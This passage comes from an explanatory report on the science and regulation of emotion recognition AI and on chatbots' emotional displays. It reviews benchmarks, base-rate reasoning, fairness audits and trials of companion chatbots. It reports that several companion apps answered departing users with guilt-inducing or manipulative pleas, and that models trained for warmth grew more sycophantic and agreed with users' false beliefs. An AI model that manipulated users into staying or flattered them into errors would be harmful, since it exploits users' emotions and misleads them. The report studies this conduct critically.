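More data of the same kind will not solve this problem. If software reproduced observers' labels perfectly, all the people it labelled "angry" might have been angry, or half of them might have been concentrating and the observers misread them. Both explanations fit every recording and every label. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) states the general point mathematically. Let *o* be everything one can observe and *z* a hidden state such as anger. Any rule *q*(*z* | *o*) for assigning hidden states to observations gives a joint distribution *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*), and all of these distributions predict the same observations. Ruling out the wrong ones requires something else, such as a new kind of measurement or a well-supported theory.

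Some hidden conditions do meet this standard. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of diabetic eye disease, which software can detect in photographs of the retina. Doctors have defined the disease clinically and know why it produces visible damage. Emotion researchers have no comparable definition of anger and don't agree on how it must affect the face.

Inoshita concludes that the person who has an emotion should have the final say on what it means. This conclusion depends on the limits of measurement and on the moral premise that nobody should treat a system as an authority on something it cannot recover. It would give the bank's caller a reason to have a "hostile" label removed from her file without proving how she felt, although self-reports could still be wrong.

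### What a scowl implies

Even if researchers could measure felt anger perfectly, a scowl might be weak evidence of it. Most studies measure how often angry people scowl, but the user of an emotion recognition system wants to know how often scowling people are angry. Barrett and colleagues call inferring the feeling from the face a "reverse inference". How often that inference is correct depends on the base rate, the share of people who are angry to begin with.

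The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 10% of people in a queue are angry, that 30% of angry people scowl, and that 10% of everyone else scowls. Among 1,000 people:

- 100 are angry, and 30 of them scowl.
- 900 are not angry, and 90 of them scowl.
- 120 people scowl in total, of whom 30 are angry.

The chance that a scowling person is angry is therefore 30 out of 120, or 25%. That is higher than the 10% chance for the whole group, but a guard who treats every scowling person as angry will be wrong three times out of four. The guard will also miss 70 of the 100 angry people. The absence of a scowl lowers the chance of anger only from 10% to about 8%.

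The table shows what happens if one of the invented numbers changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Chance that a scowling person is angry |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Only 2% of people are angry | 6% |
| 50% of people are angry | 75% |
| 30% of people who are not angry also scowl | 10% |
| 90% of angry people scowl | 50% |

The second and third rows might describe a bank's general enquiries line and its complaints line. If the same software detected the same expression on a video call to each, the customer on the complaints line would be much more likely to be angry. A vendor that tests its product on recordings in which half the people are angry will therefore get much better results than a buyer who uses it where anger is rare.

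The fourth row shows the effect of context. In an exam hall, many people scowl because they are concentrating. If people who are not angry scowl as often as angry people do, someone who scowls is no more likely to be angry than anyone else, and the chance of anger stays at 10%. The last row assumes a more reliable expression, with nearly all angry people scowling. Half of the people who scowl would still not be angry, because far more people are not angry to begin with.

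Additional clues can help. Suppose that 40% of angry people raise their voices and 10% of others do. If someone who scowls also raises their voice, the chance that they are angry rises from 25% to 57%, provided the two signs are independent within each group. They may well not be, since a person trying to talk over a noisy crowd might both screw up her face and raise her voice. Counting the two signs as separate evidence would then overstate the chance of anger.

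Cultural differences can also invalidate the calculation. If angry people in a population scowled so slightly that a camera detected the scowl in only 10% of them, the camera would flag angry and calm people equally often, even though a friend might see the scowl clearly.

Nobody yet has real numbers to replace the invented ones for a bank's callers. The pooled studies give a rough figure for how often the predicted facial expression accompanies an emotion, but they seldom report how often it appears without that emotion, and the share of callers who are angry will vary by bank. A bank could estimate the last two figures by asking a random sample of callers how they felt, though it would miss some angry customers who hang up before answering.

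## How well AI systems infer emotion, and what that means for the legal lines

A vendor can support its claims with scores from benchmarks, the standard sets of labelled examples that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks test whether software can predict what observers will say about a face, a voice or a message, and on some recent ones software agrees with a human expert at least as well as a second expert does. When researchers have asked people what they themselves felt or meant to express, both software and human observers have usually been much worse at matching their answers.

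### How researchers build and score benchmarks

To build a benchmark, researchers collect images, recordings or texts, label each one, and keep some out of the training data. They then run the software on those examples and compare its output with the labels. The labels may come from annotators, the people in the recordings, or the instructions those people received.

In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR* (Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues, 2026), twenty volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets looked at photographs of emotional faces and were asked to try to feel each emotion before copying the expression. The researchers used the emotion in the photograph as the label, so even a perfect score would only have shown that the software could tell which kind of face someone was trying to make. The best system scored 51% on two people who were not in its training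 data. OpenFace, a standard face-analysis program, did little better than chance because the headset hid the eyes and brows.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be misleading when an emotion is rare. In the invented queue of 1,000 people, 30 of the 100 angry people scowl, as do 90 of the other 900. A guard who assumes that only the scowling people are angry will judge 84% of the queue correctly, while one who assumes that nobody is angry will judge 90% correctly.

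Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged people who are angry) with recall (the share of angry people who are flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The first guard has a precision of 25% and a recall of 30%, which gives an F1 score of 27%. The second guard never finds an angry person and scores zero.

### Faces

Widely used programs such as FaceReader, Affdex and OpenFace first detect muscle movements and then match combinations of them to emotions. For example, raised inner brows, lowered brows and downturned lips count as sadness, according to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships*. This method depends on people making the predicted face when they feel the emotion, and they often don't. The programs also do worse on natural expressions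 than on posed ones. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* cites a validation study in which Affdex identified whether expressions were positive or negative with 73% accuracy in pictures of typical expressions, but 55% in video.

Newer general-purpose models can answer questions about an image without a fixed list of muscle movements. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues tested eleven of these models on 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

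Agreement was low even between pairs of experts, averaging 0.20 across all 40 emotions and 0.47 on the five they agreed about most, which included anger and amusement. They agreed no better than chance on "interest", which is a concern for anyone buying software that claims to measure pupils' or customers' interest from their faces.

When the models wrote out their ratings for the five best emotions, their agreement with individual experts averaged 0.43. The researchers then asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion and recorded the probability the model gave to "yes". The average rose to 0.55, and all eleven models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did, but only one clearly did better than the combined judgement of three experts. A commercial face model from Hume did about as well as an expert.

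An earlier evaluation using the same portraits concluded that such models were hardly better than guessing. Its main prompt required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected only three had to list 22 others it had not detected. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at chance level with that prompt and 0.43 with another. A low score may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

The people in the portraits do not exist, so neither the experts nor the models could be right or wrong about their feelings. Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe the ratings as records of perceived expression.

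### Video

Video adds movement and sound, but cameras and microphones often miss some of the information. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on clips with missing or degraded input. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an F1 score of 47%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano had 26%. When facial details were already poor, removing the sound lowered Gemini's score from 50% to 37%. Several of the models were small, cheap versions, and the leading models might do better, but a company scoring thousands of calls a day has a reason to choose a cheap one.

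Small specialised models still beat general commercial models on older emotion datasets, according to the survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026). On newer benchmarks designed for language models, the commercial models are competitive even with models tuned for emotion. A vendor can therefore make either type of product look better by choosing the benchmark.

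### Tests against people's own reports

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social-media posts from 123 Americans, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Five language models from 2024 and several human readers then tried to identify those emotions from a list of 27, plus "neutral". The models' average F1 score was 40%. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 32%, and other readers scored 28%.

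The models found half of the emotions that people had chosen for their own posts, but when the models named an emotion, it matched the writer's choice only 38% of the time (both figures are averages across emotions). People could label posts up to a year old, and the researchers asked what each post expressed, which may differ from what the writer felt at the time.

Emotions are no easier to infer from what people write to customer service. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' own labels for their emotions in simulated chats with labels from outside annotators. Agreement was only 0.21, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators usually missed fear and relief when participants reported them.

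Voice allows a more direct comparison between perceived and felt emotion. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips labelled by observers, then tested them on 273 recorded monologues. Immediately after each recording, the speakers had rated their own activation (from calm to excited) and valence (from negative to positive). The researchers scored the models with the concordance correlation coefficient, which equals 1 only if predictions match the ratings exactly. A model therefore loses points if its predictions rise and fall with the ratings but are always too high.

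The voice model scored 0.48 when predicting observers' ratings of how excited the speakers were, but 0.03 when compared with the speakers' own ratings. For valence, or how positive or negative the emotion was, the models that read transcripts scored above 0.6 against the observers' ratings and about 0.3 against the speakers'. Imitating the observers better would not have solved this problem, because the observers' ratings also matched the speakers' poorly.

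The following table compares software with people who judged the same material. The measures differ between rows, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Source of the labels | Software | Human observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, five emotions (Hallmen and colleagues) | Experts | 0.55 on average | 0.47 |
| Social-media posts (Li and colleagues) | The authors | 0.40 on average | 0.32 or 0.28 |
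| Monologues, valence (El-Tawil and colleagues) | The speakers | 0.35 at best | 0.35 |
| Monologues, activation (El-Tawil and colleagues) | The speakers | 0.13 at best | −0.18 |

Feelings may be easier to infer when they concern something important to the speaker. One language model's score for inferring valence (how positive or negative a feeling is) was 0.8 when the subject of the monologue mattered a great deal to the speaker, and near zero when it was unimportant. The result is promising but tentative, because the same model also judged how much each subject mattered, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those judgements. If it holds up, software might correctly identify a caller distraught about losing her savings and still fail on most routine calls.

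Facial software is similarly uneven. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) used the commercial program iMotions to analyse 148 Korean adults as they watched short films. People who reported more joy also tended to show more of it, but this relationship was weak or absent for sadness. During sad films, participants typically rated their sadness at 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9, but the software recorded hardly more negative expression than during neutral films, with medians of 0.18 and 0.17 on the study's logarithmic scale. Participants watched alone and might have shown more sadness in company.

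### Whom the software misreads

In an early audit, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. One rated Black players as angrier than white players, even after Rhue accounted for how much they smiled. The other rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Companies have replaced their models since then, so these results do not show how today's products perform.

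Face shape and make-up can also cause software to misclassify emotions. In the Korean study, iMotions produced implausibly high readings for seven of the original 158 participants. When Choi and colleagues checked such cases by hand, they found that it had classified eyebrow shape or make-up as sadness, naturally large eyes as fear, and the shape of some people's lips as disgust. They removed these people from the analysis. A recruiter who did not check the readings would see only that the software had rated an applicant as sad or afraid.

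Group differences in expression can cause errors even if the software measures every face correctly. Korean women and men reported similar joy during the cheerful films, but the women smiled more. An employer who compared smiles would therefore underestimate the men's enjoyment. Age and culture raise the same problem, as the failure of an American-trained model on Japanese viewers showed.

Some of these studies left out disabled people. Choi and colleagues recruited only healthy adults with no history of psychiatric or neurological disorders. A Dutch study of positive emotions excluded people with mental health conditions or a history of speech disorders. Such exclusions make an experiment easier to interpret, but its results cannot show how software would treat a job applicant with facial paralysis or a stammer. An employer's software could have high average accuracy and still be wrong about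 nearly all such applicants.

### A system that passed

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify a facial emotion recognition system themselves. The system came from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and assessed the system in two of the catalogue's six areas, reliability and fairness.

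They first rebuilt the original model, which sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was 54% accurate, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Further tests showed that its confidence averaged only about 27%, and that its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, when the maximum for four options is about 1.39. The model gave almost equal probability to all four emotions and reported whichever was slightly ahead, which the accuracy figure alone did not show.

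Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model and trained it on more varied images. Its accuracy was 68%, above the 60% minimum, and its confidence was 79%. They treated the higher confidence as an improvement, but it exceeded the accuracy by more than ten points, which suggests that the model was overconfident. A user who took its confidence literally would trust it too much.

The new model passed on fairness as well, despite these differences:

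| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 70% |
| Men | 66% |
| White people | nearly 70% |
| Asian people | 67% |
| Black people | 62% |
| People aged 70 and over | 46% |

The researchers considered the race gap of almost eight points acceptable. They did not fix the result for older people, because they could not find enough training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that other uses would require a fix. It would be irresponsible to use the same model to score callers to a bank, many of whom are over 70, but a buyer who saw only "passed for fairness" would not know that.

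The assessment also never compared the model's output with what viewers of the film felt. An outside assessor would have been more independent but might have missed this too, if the checklist required only agreement with labels. Mukundan and colleagues propose that an organisation first state the exact claim it wants to rely on, then provide evidence for it and specify what will happen if the evidence fails. For RIOT, "this face resembles faces that people call angry" would need much less evidence than "this viewer is angry". The first claim can be enough for an art installation, but an employer who wants to discipline someone for anger needs the second and would also have to show that the anger affected the person's work.

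### What workers expect

Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). The newspaper relied partly on patent records, which show what companies have considered but not whether they sell it.

Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written survey answers from 395 American adults in *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023). Some respondents thought emotion AI might help their employers support their wellbeing or reduce bias, but the risks they described outweighed these benefits. They feared for their jobs and expected the systems to worsen stigma, for example against people with mental illness. Some said they would fake the expected emotions, and others said they would quit.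 The survey measured expectations, not how often monitored workers suffer these harms.

If workers fake the expected emotions, monitoring will make its own data less valid. A call-centre agent who knows that the software scores a cheerful voice highly will learn to sound cheerful. Her manager may then see rising scores and conclude that morale has improved, although the agent is more exhausted. Customers have less reason to fake emotions unless they learn that sounding angry gets them to a senior employee faster.

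### Biometric data and text

The science gives little support to a rule that covers voices and faces but not text. On the monologues, the voice model predicted speakers' own valence ratings less well (0.26) than models that used transcripts (0.31 to 0.34). None of them predicted activation well. An employer may learn as much about an employee's mood from what she writes as from how she speaks, and has the same power over her either way.

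One can still defend the distinction because people have more control over their words than over their pulse or tone of voice, and a camera can record someone who is not trying to communicate. But this argument is weaker at work, where employees have to write emails and may reveal more than they intend.

The main justification for the distinction is administrative convenience. It spares authorities from examining every spam filter, writing assistant and chatbot that responds to the tone of a message. It also matches the AI Act's other rules on emotion recognition. California's AB 1883 shows that a legislature can avoid the distinction by limiting the use instead.

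### Workers and customers

The scientific doubts apply to customers as much as to workers. Software could even work better on workers, because an employer can build a baseline for them. The Dutch data protection authority has called emotion recognition "dubious and risky" and mentions customer service as one use of the technology, according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns*.

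The imbalance of power supports the stricter rule for workers, who may have to give up their income to avoid the software. Some customers have little choice either, such as a borrower who must persuade her bank to delay repossessing her home. A low score could harm her more than it would harm many employees. The distinction between workers and customers is easy to apply, but it is only a rough guide to who can refuse the software.

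### Emotion, fatigue and pain

Treating fatigue differently from anger makes scientific sense because researchers can test for fatigue without relying on observers' opinions of who looks tired. They can keep volunteers awake for a night, measure how much their reactions slow, and test whether a camera detects the decline. This brings fatigue closer to the standard that diabetic eye disease meets. Manufacturers still have to prove that each product works on the drivers who will use it.

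The argument doesn't extend easily to pain. A scan may show an injury, but the severity of pain is a private experience that doctors usually have to ask about. Facial expressions of pain raise many of the same questions about validity as expressions of anger. Recital 18 nevertheless classes both pain and fatigue as physical states. This is convenient for medicine and road safety, and a hospital may have good reasons to monitor a patient who can't speak, but the patient's need for monitoring doesn't make the measurement reliable.

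Information about fatigue and pain can be as sensitive as information about emotion. A warehouse employer that tracks tiredness may discover that a worker has a newborn or an illness, and can use the measurement against her even if it has scientific support. Because the workplace ban does not cover physical states, it leaves a gap that other laws must fill.

### A smile and happiness

The difference between detecting a smile and inferring happiness has the strongest scientific support of the four. Anyone can watch the recording and check whether the person smiled. In Choi and colleagues' study, iMotions scores for joyful expressions agreed closely with a trained rater's (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Concluding that the person is happy requires a further inference, and positive feelings do not all look alike.

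For *More than just smiling* (2026), Manokara, Teulings and colleagues filmed 163 Dutch speakers as they described times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinctive sign of only eight of these emotions, including elation. Nine others had different facial signs, such as a raised chin for determination, and five, including admiration, had none. Participants picked the few seconds in which they thought they were most expressive, so everyday expressions are probably even less distinctive.

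Researchers can analyze facial expressions without inferring emotions. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* used automated facial analysis to study how expressions spread between people on video calls. The researchers treated the face as a channel of communication and declined to infer what anyone felt.

An employer has less reason to distinguish carefully between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion. A shop that counts its cashiers' smiles and rewards those who smile most pressures them to display an emotion without inferring that they feel one. A law that forbids only the inference will not protect them from that pressure. The distinction therefore works better for regulating what vendors claim than for regulating how employers treat people.

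### If the software becomes accurate

Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) describes the AI Act as restricting emotion recognition "largely because today’s systems are unreliable". If this were the only reason, the case for a ban would weaken as the software improved. An employer could argue that the ban should not apply to a reliable tool.

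Higher benchmark scores alone would not prove that employer right. Models' ratings of faces already match experts' ratings more closely than experts' ratings match each other, but this has not shown that the models can infer what people feel. Better predictions of self-reported emotions, across different groups of people and in the setting where the employer plans to use the software, would be more relevant progress. The results for emotionally important monologues suggest that such progress is possible.

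In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), the philosopher Alexandra Prégent assumes that software will be able to infer emotions reliably in real time, adjusting for individual and cultural differences, and asks what would follow. Prégent begins by observing that people use expressions to do things as well as to reveal what they feel. A nurse who hides her fear reassures a patient. Someone who apologises while still irritated commits himself to repairing a relationship.

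These acts work only if other people cannot see every feeling behind them. If a device showed the patient that the nurse was afraid, her calm voice would no longer reassure him. If it labelled the apology "irritation", the other person might reject it as insincere. Prégent concludes that greater accuracy does not straightforwardly justify using such systems and may sometimes be a reason to restrict them.

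Leiden University's account of the research describes a scenario in which software flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable just before an operation. The software has correctly detected that she is upset. She is going through a divorce and worrying about a child, but she left those problems at home and believes she can operate safely. To get back into the operating theatre, she has to explain her private life to her employer.

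A patient might reasonably want the hospital to know if the surgeon was in no state to operate. But even an accurate reading of her distress would not show that she was likely to make a mistake. The hospital would need separate evidence that surgeons with such readings perform worse. A test of her alertness or coordination might show whether she was fit to operate, without exposing her divorce. The scenario is therefore a stronger argument against using emotion as a proxy for ability than against all monitoring.

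Prégent considers the objection that people would adapt, as they have to other technologies that reduced privacy, and might stop caring whether a colleague's smile was heartfelt. Prégent replies that new customs would not preserve the same goods. If people judged every promise of forgiveness by the speaker's current feelings, nobody could commit to forgiving someone before the resentment had gone. This is plausible for a world of constant monitoring, but it is a prediction about social customs, and people might instead learn to ignore the readings or consider it rude to look at them.

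Another objection is that accurate readings could expose people who use a friendly manner to deceive or exploit others. Prégent accepts that such readings might prevent some harm, and that closer scrutiny may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings with independent safeguards, but worries that institutions would extend the practice to ordinary life. *Emotional privacy*, the dissertation Prégent defended at Leiden in September 2026, proposes a distinct moral right to manage how easily others can read one's emotions.

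Part of this argument already applies to inaccurate software. A manager who trusts the software's reading will override an employee's own account of her feelings whether the reading is right or wrong. If it is wrong, she loses control over how she presents herself and also has to answer for an emotion she did not have. More accurate software would remove only the second harm.

A vendor that could prove its software detected the anger people actually feel would have a strong defence against a charge of deceptive advertising, and could more easily meet the AI Act's accuracy requirements. The bank's callers would benefit from fewer false labels. Its employees, however, could no longer hide their irritation by staying polite, so for them the case for the workplace ban could become stronger as the software improved.

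## Experiments and usage data on emotional display and disclosure

Researchers can measure how a chatbot's displays of emotion affect people without knowing what the chatbot feels, by randomly assigning users to a warmer or colder version and comparing the results. Such experiments show that emotional displays can keep people in a conversation and make them more attached to the chatbot. It is much less clear how these displays affect loneliness, or what effect telling users that the chatbot is artificial has.

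### Pleas at the moment of leaving

People often say goodbye to chatbots, which tells the company they are about to close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched conversation logs for 60 common farewells. They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and 12% of conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

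To see how companion apps respond when a user leaves, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with an app and then said it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and judged which were emotionally manipulative, for example because they made the user feel guilty.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
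| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish; the share for all six apps is 31%. The abstract calls the farewells "real", although software wrote the user's side of every conversation. The audit therefore shows how these apps treated a new user in 2025, but not how often actual customers receive such replies. Flourish shows that a companion app can simply accept a goodbye. It was also the only one that sold no premium add-ons.

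In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell chosen from a short list. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day (neutral) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
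| Grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user has not given an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages that people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one person whom Jessie had "grabbed", who offered to come back after eight that evening.

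The curiosity hook worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges. Readers rated the hook ("one more thing") as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but unlike the needy and coercive replies, it did not make them more inclined to quit the app or criticise the company. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the needy and coercive replies and keep the curiosity hook, which holds people longest.

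How legislators define the tactic affects which messages a law covers. Washington's and Oregon's bans on simulated abandonment fit "I exist solely for you" well, but not "one more thing", which doesn't simulate abandonment. China's requirement that providers end the service promptly when a user asks to leave would cover both.

The experiment is limited evidence of harm. The participants were paid, had known Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Staying another 80 seconds did them little harm. The results would help an authority show that such messages change behaviour, but not whether the widow in the earlier example would keep paying for her subscription.

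### A month with a warmer model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied attachment over a longer period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with its user through behaviour such as simulating emotion, claiming experiences of its own or showing a personal interest.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, *v*, that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added *λv* to the model's internal state, *h*. The model was warmest at *λ* = 1, cold and formal at −1, and behaved as usual at 0. This let the researchers set the amount of warmth precisely, and users could not easily undo it by asking the model to behave differently.

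They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
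| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Believing that AI is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Participants' sadness at parting grew over the same month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as a gap between liking something and wanting it, which also occurs in addiction.

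They found the same pattern in 23% of individual participants, who wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person develops this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. The difference is about nine points between warm conversations about personal matters and cold ones about politics. The pattern is based on trends in people's ratings, so it is not a diagnosis of dependence.

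Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth (a *λ* of about 0.5), and the warmest version put some people off. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 behaved as if its *λ* were 0.28. A law that targets only extravagant declarations of love could therefore miss the moderate warmth that produces the most attachment.

In the trial, half of the participants also had a model that could draw on their earlier conversations, and this memory had little effect on attachment. Participants found warm models more personalised than cold ones even when the warm models had no memory. The EU's proposal to switch off memory by default for minors may therefore achieve less than its drafters expect, although children might respond differently.

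Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined). People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The sessions were short and closely monitored, and an average over the general population could hide harm to a small number of vulnerable people.

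### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, this time with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

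In the revised paper, the researchers report no significant effect of the voice or the type of conversation on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. Accounts of the first version, which describe more complicated results, still circulate. In its summary, for instance, OpenAI says that impersonal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use.

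The finding about heavy use is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the number of minutes. Someone who became lonelier during the month for another reason may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. OpenAI acknowledges that such correlations do not establish cause.

According to Gizmodo, the trial's companion study of usage data drew on almost 40 million ChatGPT interactions, the behaviour of about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode over three months, and a survey of 4,076 users. Data on this scale can show how common emotional conversations are and who has them, but not what the same people would have felt without the chatbot.

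Fang and colleagues found no significant effect on dependence, while Kirk and colleagues found clear effects on attachment. One likely reason is that Kirk's group changed what the model said about itself and its user, and compared extremes, while the two voices in Fang's trial differed less. Kirk's trial was also twice as large. Neither trial detected a difference in loneliness after a month with a more expressive chatbot.

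### Relief and longer-term loneliness

Chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), also led by De Freitas, reports that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In one part of the project, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers attribute the relief mainly to feeling heard. A law that made every companion cold might therefore remove some of this benefit.

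People can feel relief after a conversation without improving over a month. The studies also make different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so their main results would not show a benefit or harm that both kinds share.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Participants also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI.

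Emotional display may have had little to do with this. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants. Asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet replaces a conversation with a colleague even if the chatbot is businesslike, and limits on simulated affection would not change that. The evidence is only suggestive, because the statistical result at 14 days was not strong. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have made a special effort to see friends.

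Observational studies that follow people over time have mixed results. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported feeling more isolated on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

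Several other studies report harms to particular people or relationships. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. These people also have the most reason to seek such support, so the finding does not show whether the companions made them worse off. Petrova's *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (2026) describes research in which companions helped users' mental health but weakened their real-world relationships. If that is right, a company could truthfully advertise the benefit while its product harmed users' friends and families.

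### Warmth and accuracy

Emotional display can also change the information that users receive. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its content. They trained five language models on the results.

The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, somewhat lower than the "10 to 30" in the paper's abstract. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task, so even an increase of 5 points can be large in relative terms.

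The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because warm models were more likely to agree with it. Users of companion chatbots will often do both at once. If a user writes that she is miserable and thinks she should stop taking her heart medicine, the model has to contradict her when agreeing would sound kindest.

When the researchers trained three of the models on colder versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so additional training alone did not cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. A company that ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had smaller and less consistent effects.

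All five models date from 2024, and today's leading models make fewer mistakes. Their developers may also have found ways to train for warmth and honesty together, which Ibrahim and colleagues consider possible. But small companion companies can cheaply adapt an older open model by much the same method as in the study. Telling users that they are talking to an AI would not reduce these errors. A duty to test a companion's accuracy with sad and mistaken users would address them directly, without anyone having to decide how much affection a companion may show.

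### The same words under another label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, asked people to describe a difficult situation and sent them replies written by a person or by a chatbot. To isolate the effect of disclosure, they varied whether a reply was labeled as human or AI independently of who wrote it. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

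In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same effect of labels across nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, yet people considered them more empathic and supportive when the label named a human author. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and was smaller for practical or analytical replies. People also valued a "human" reply less if they suspected that AI had helped to write it.

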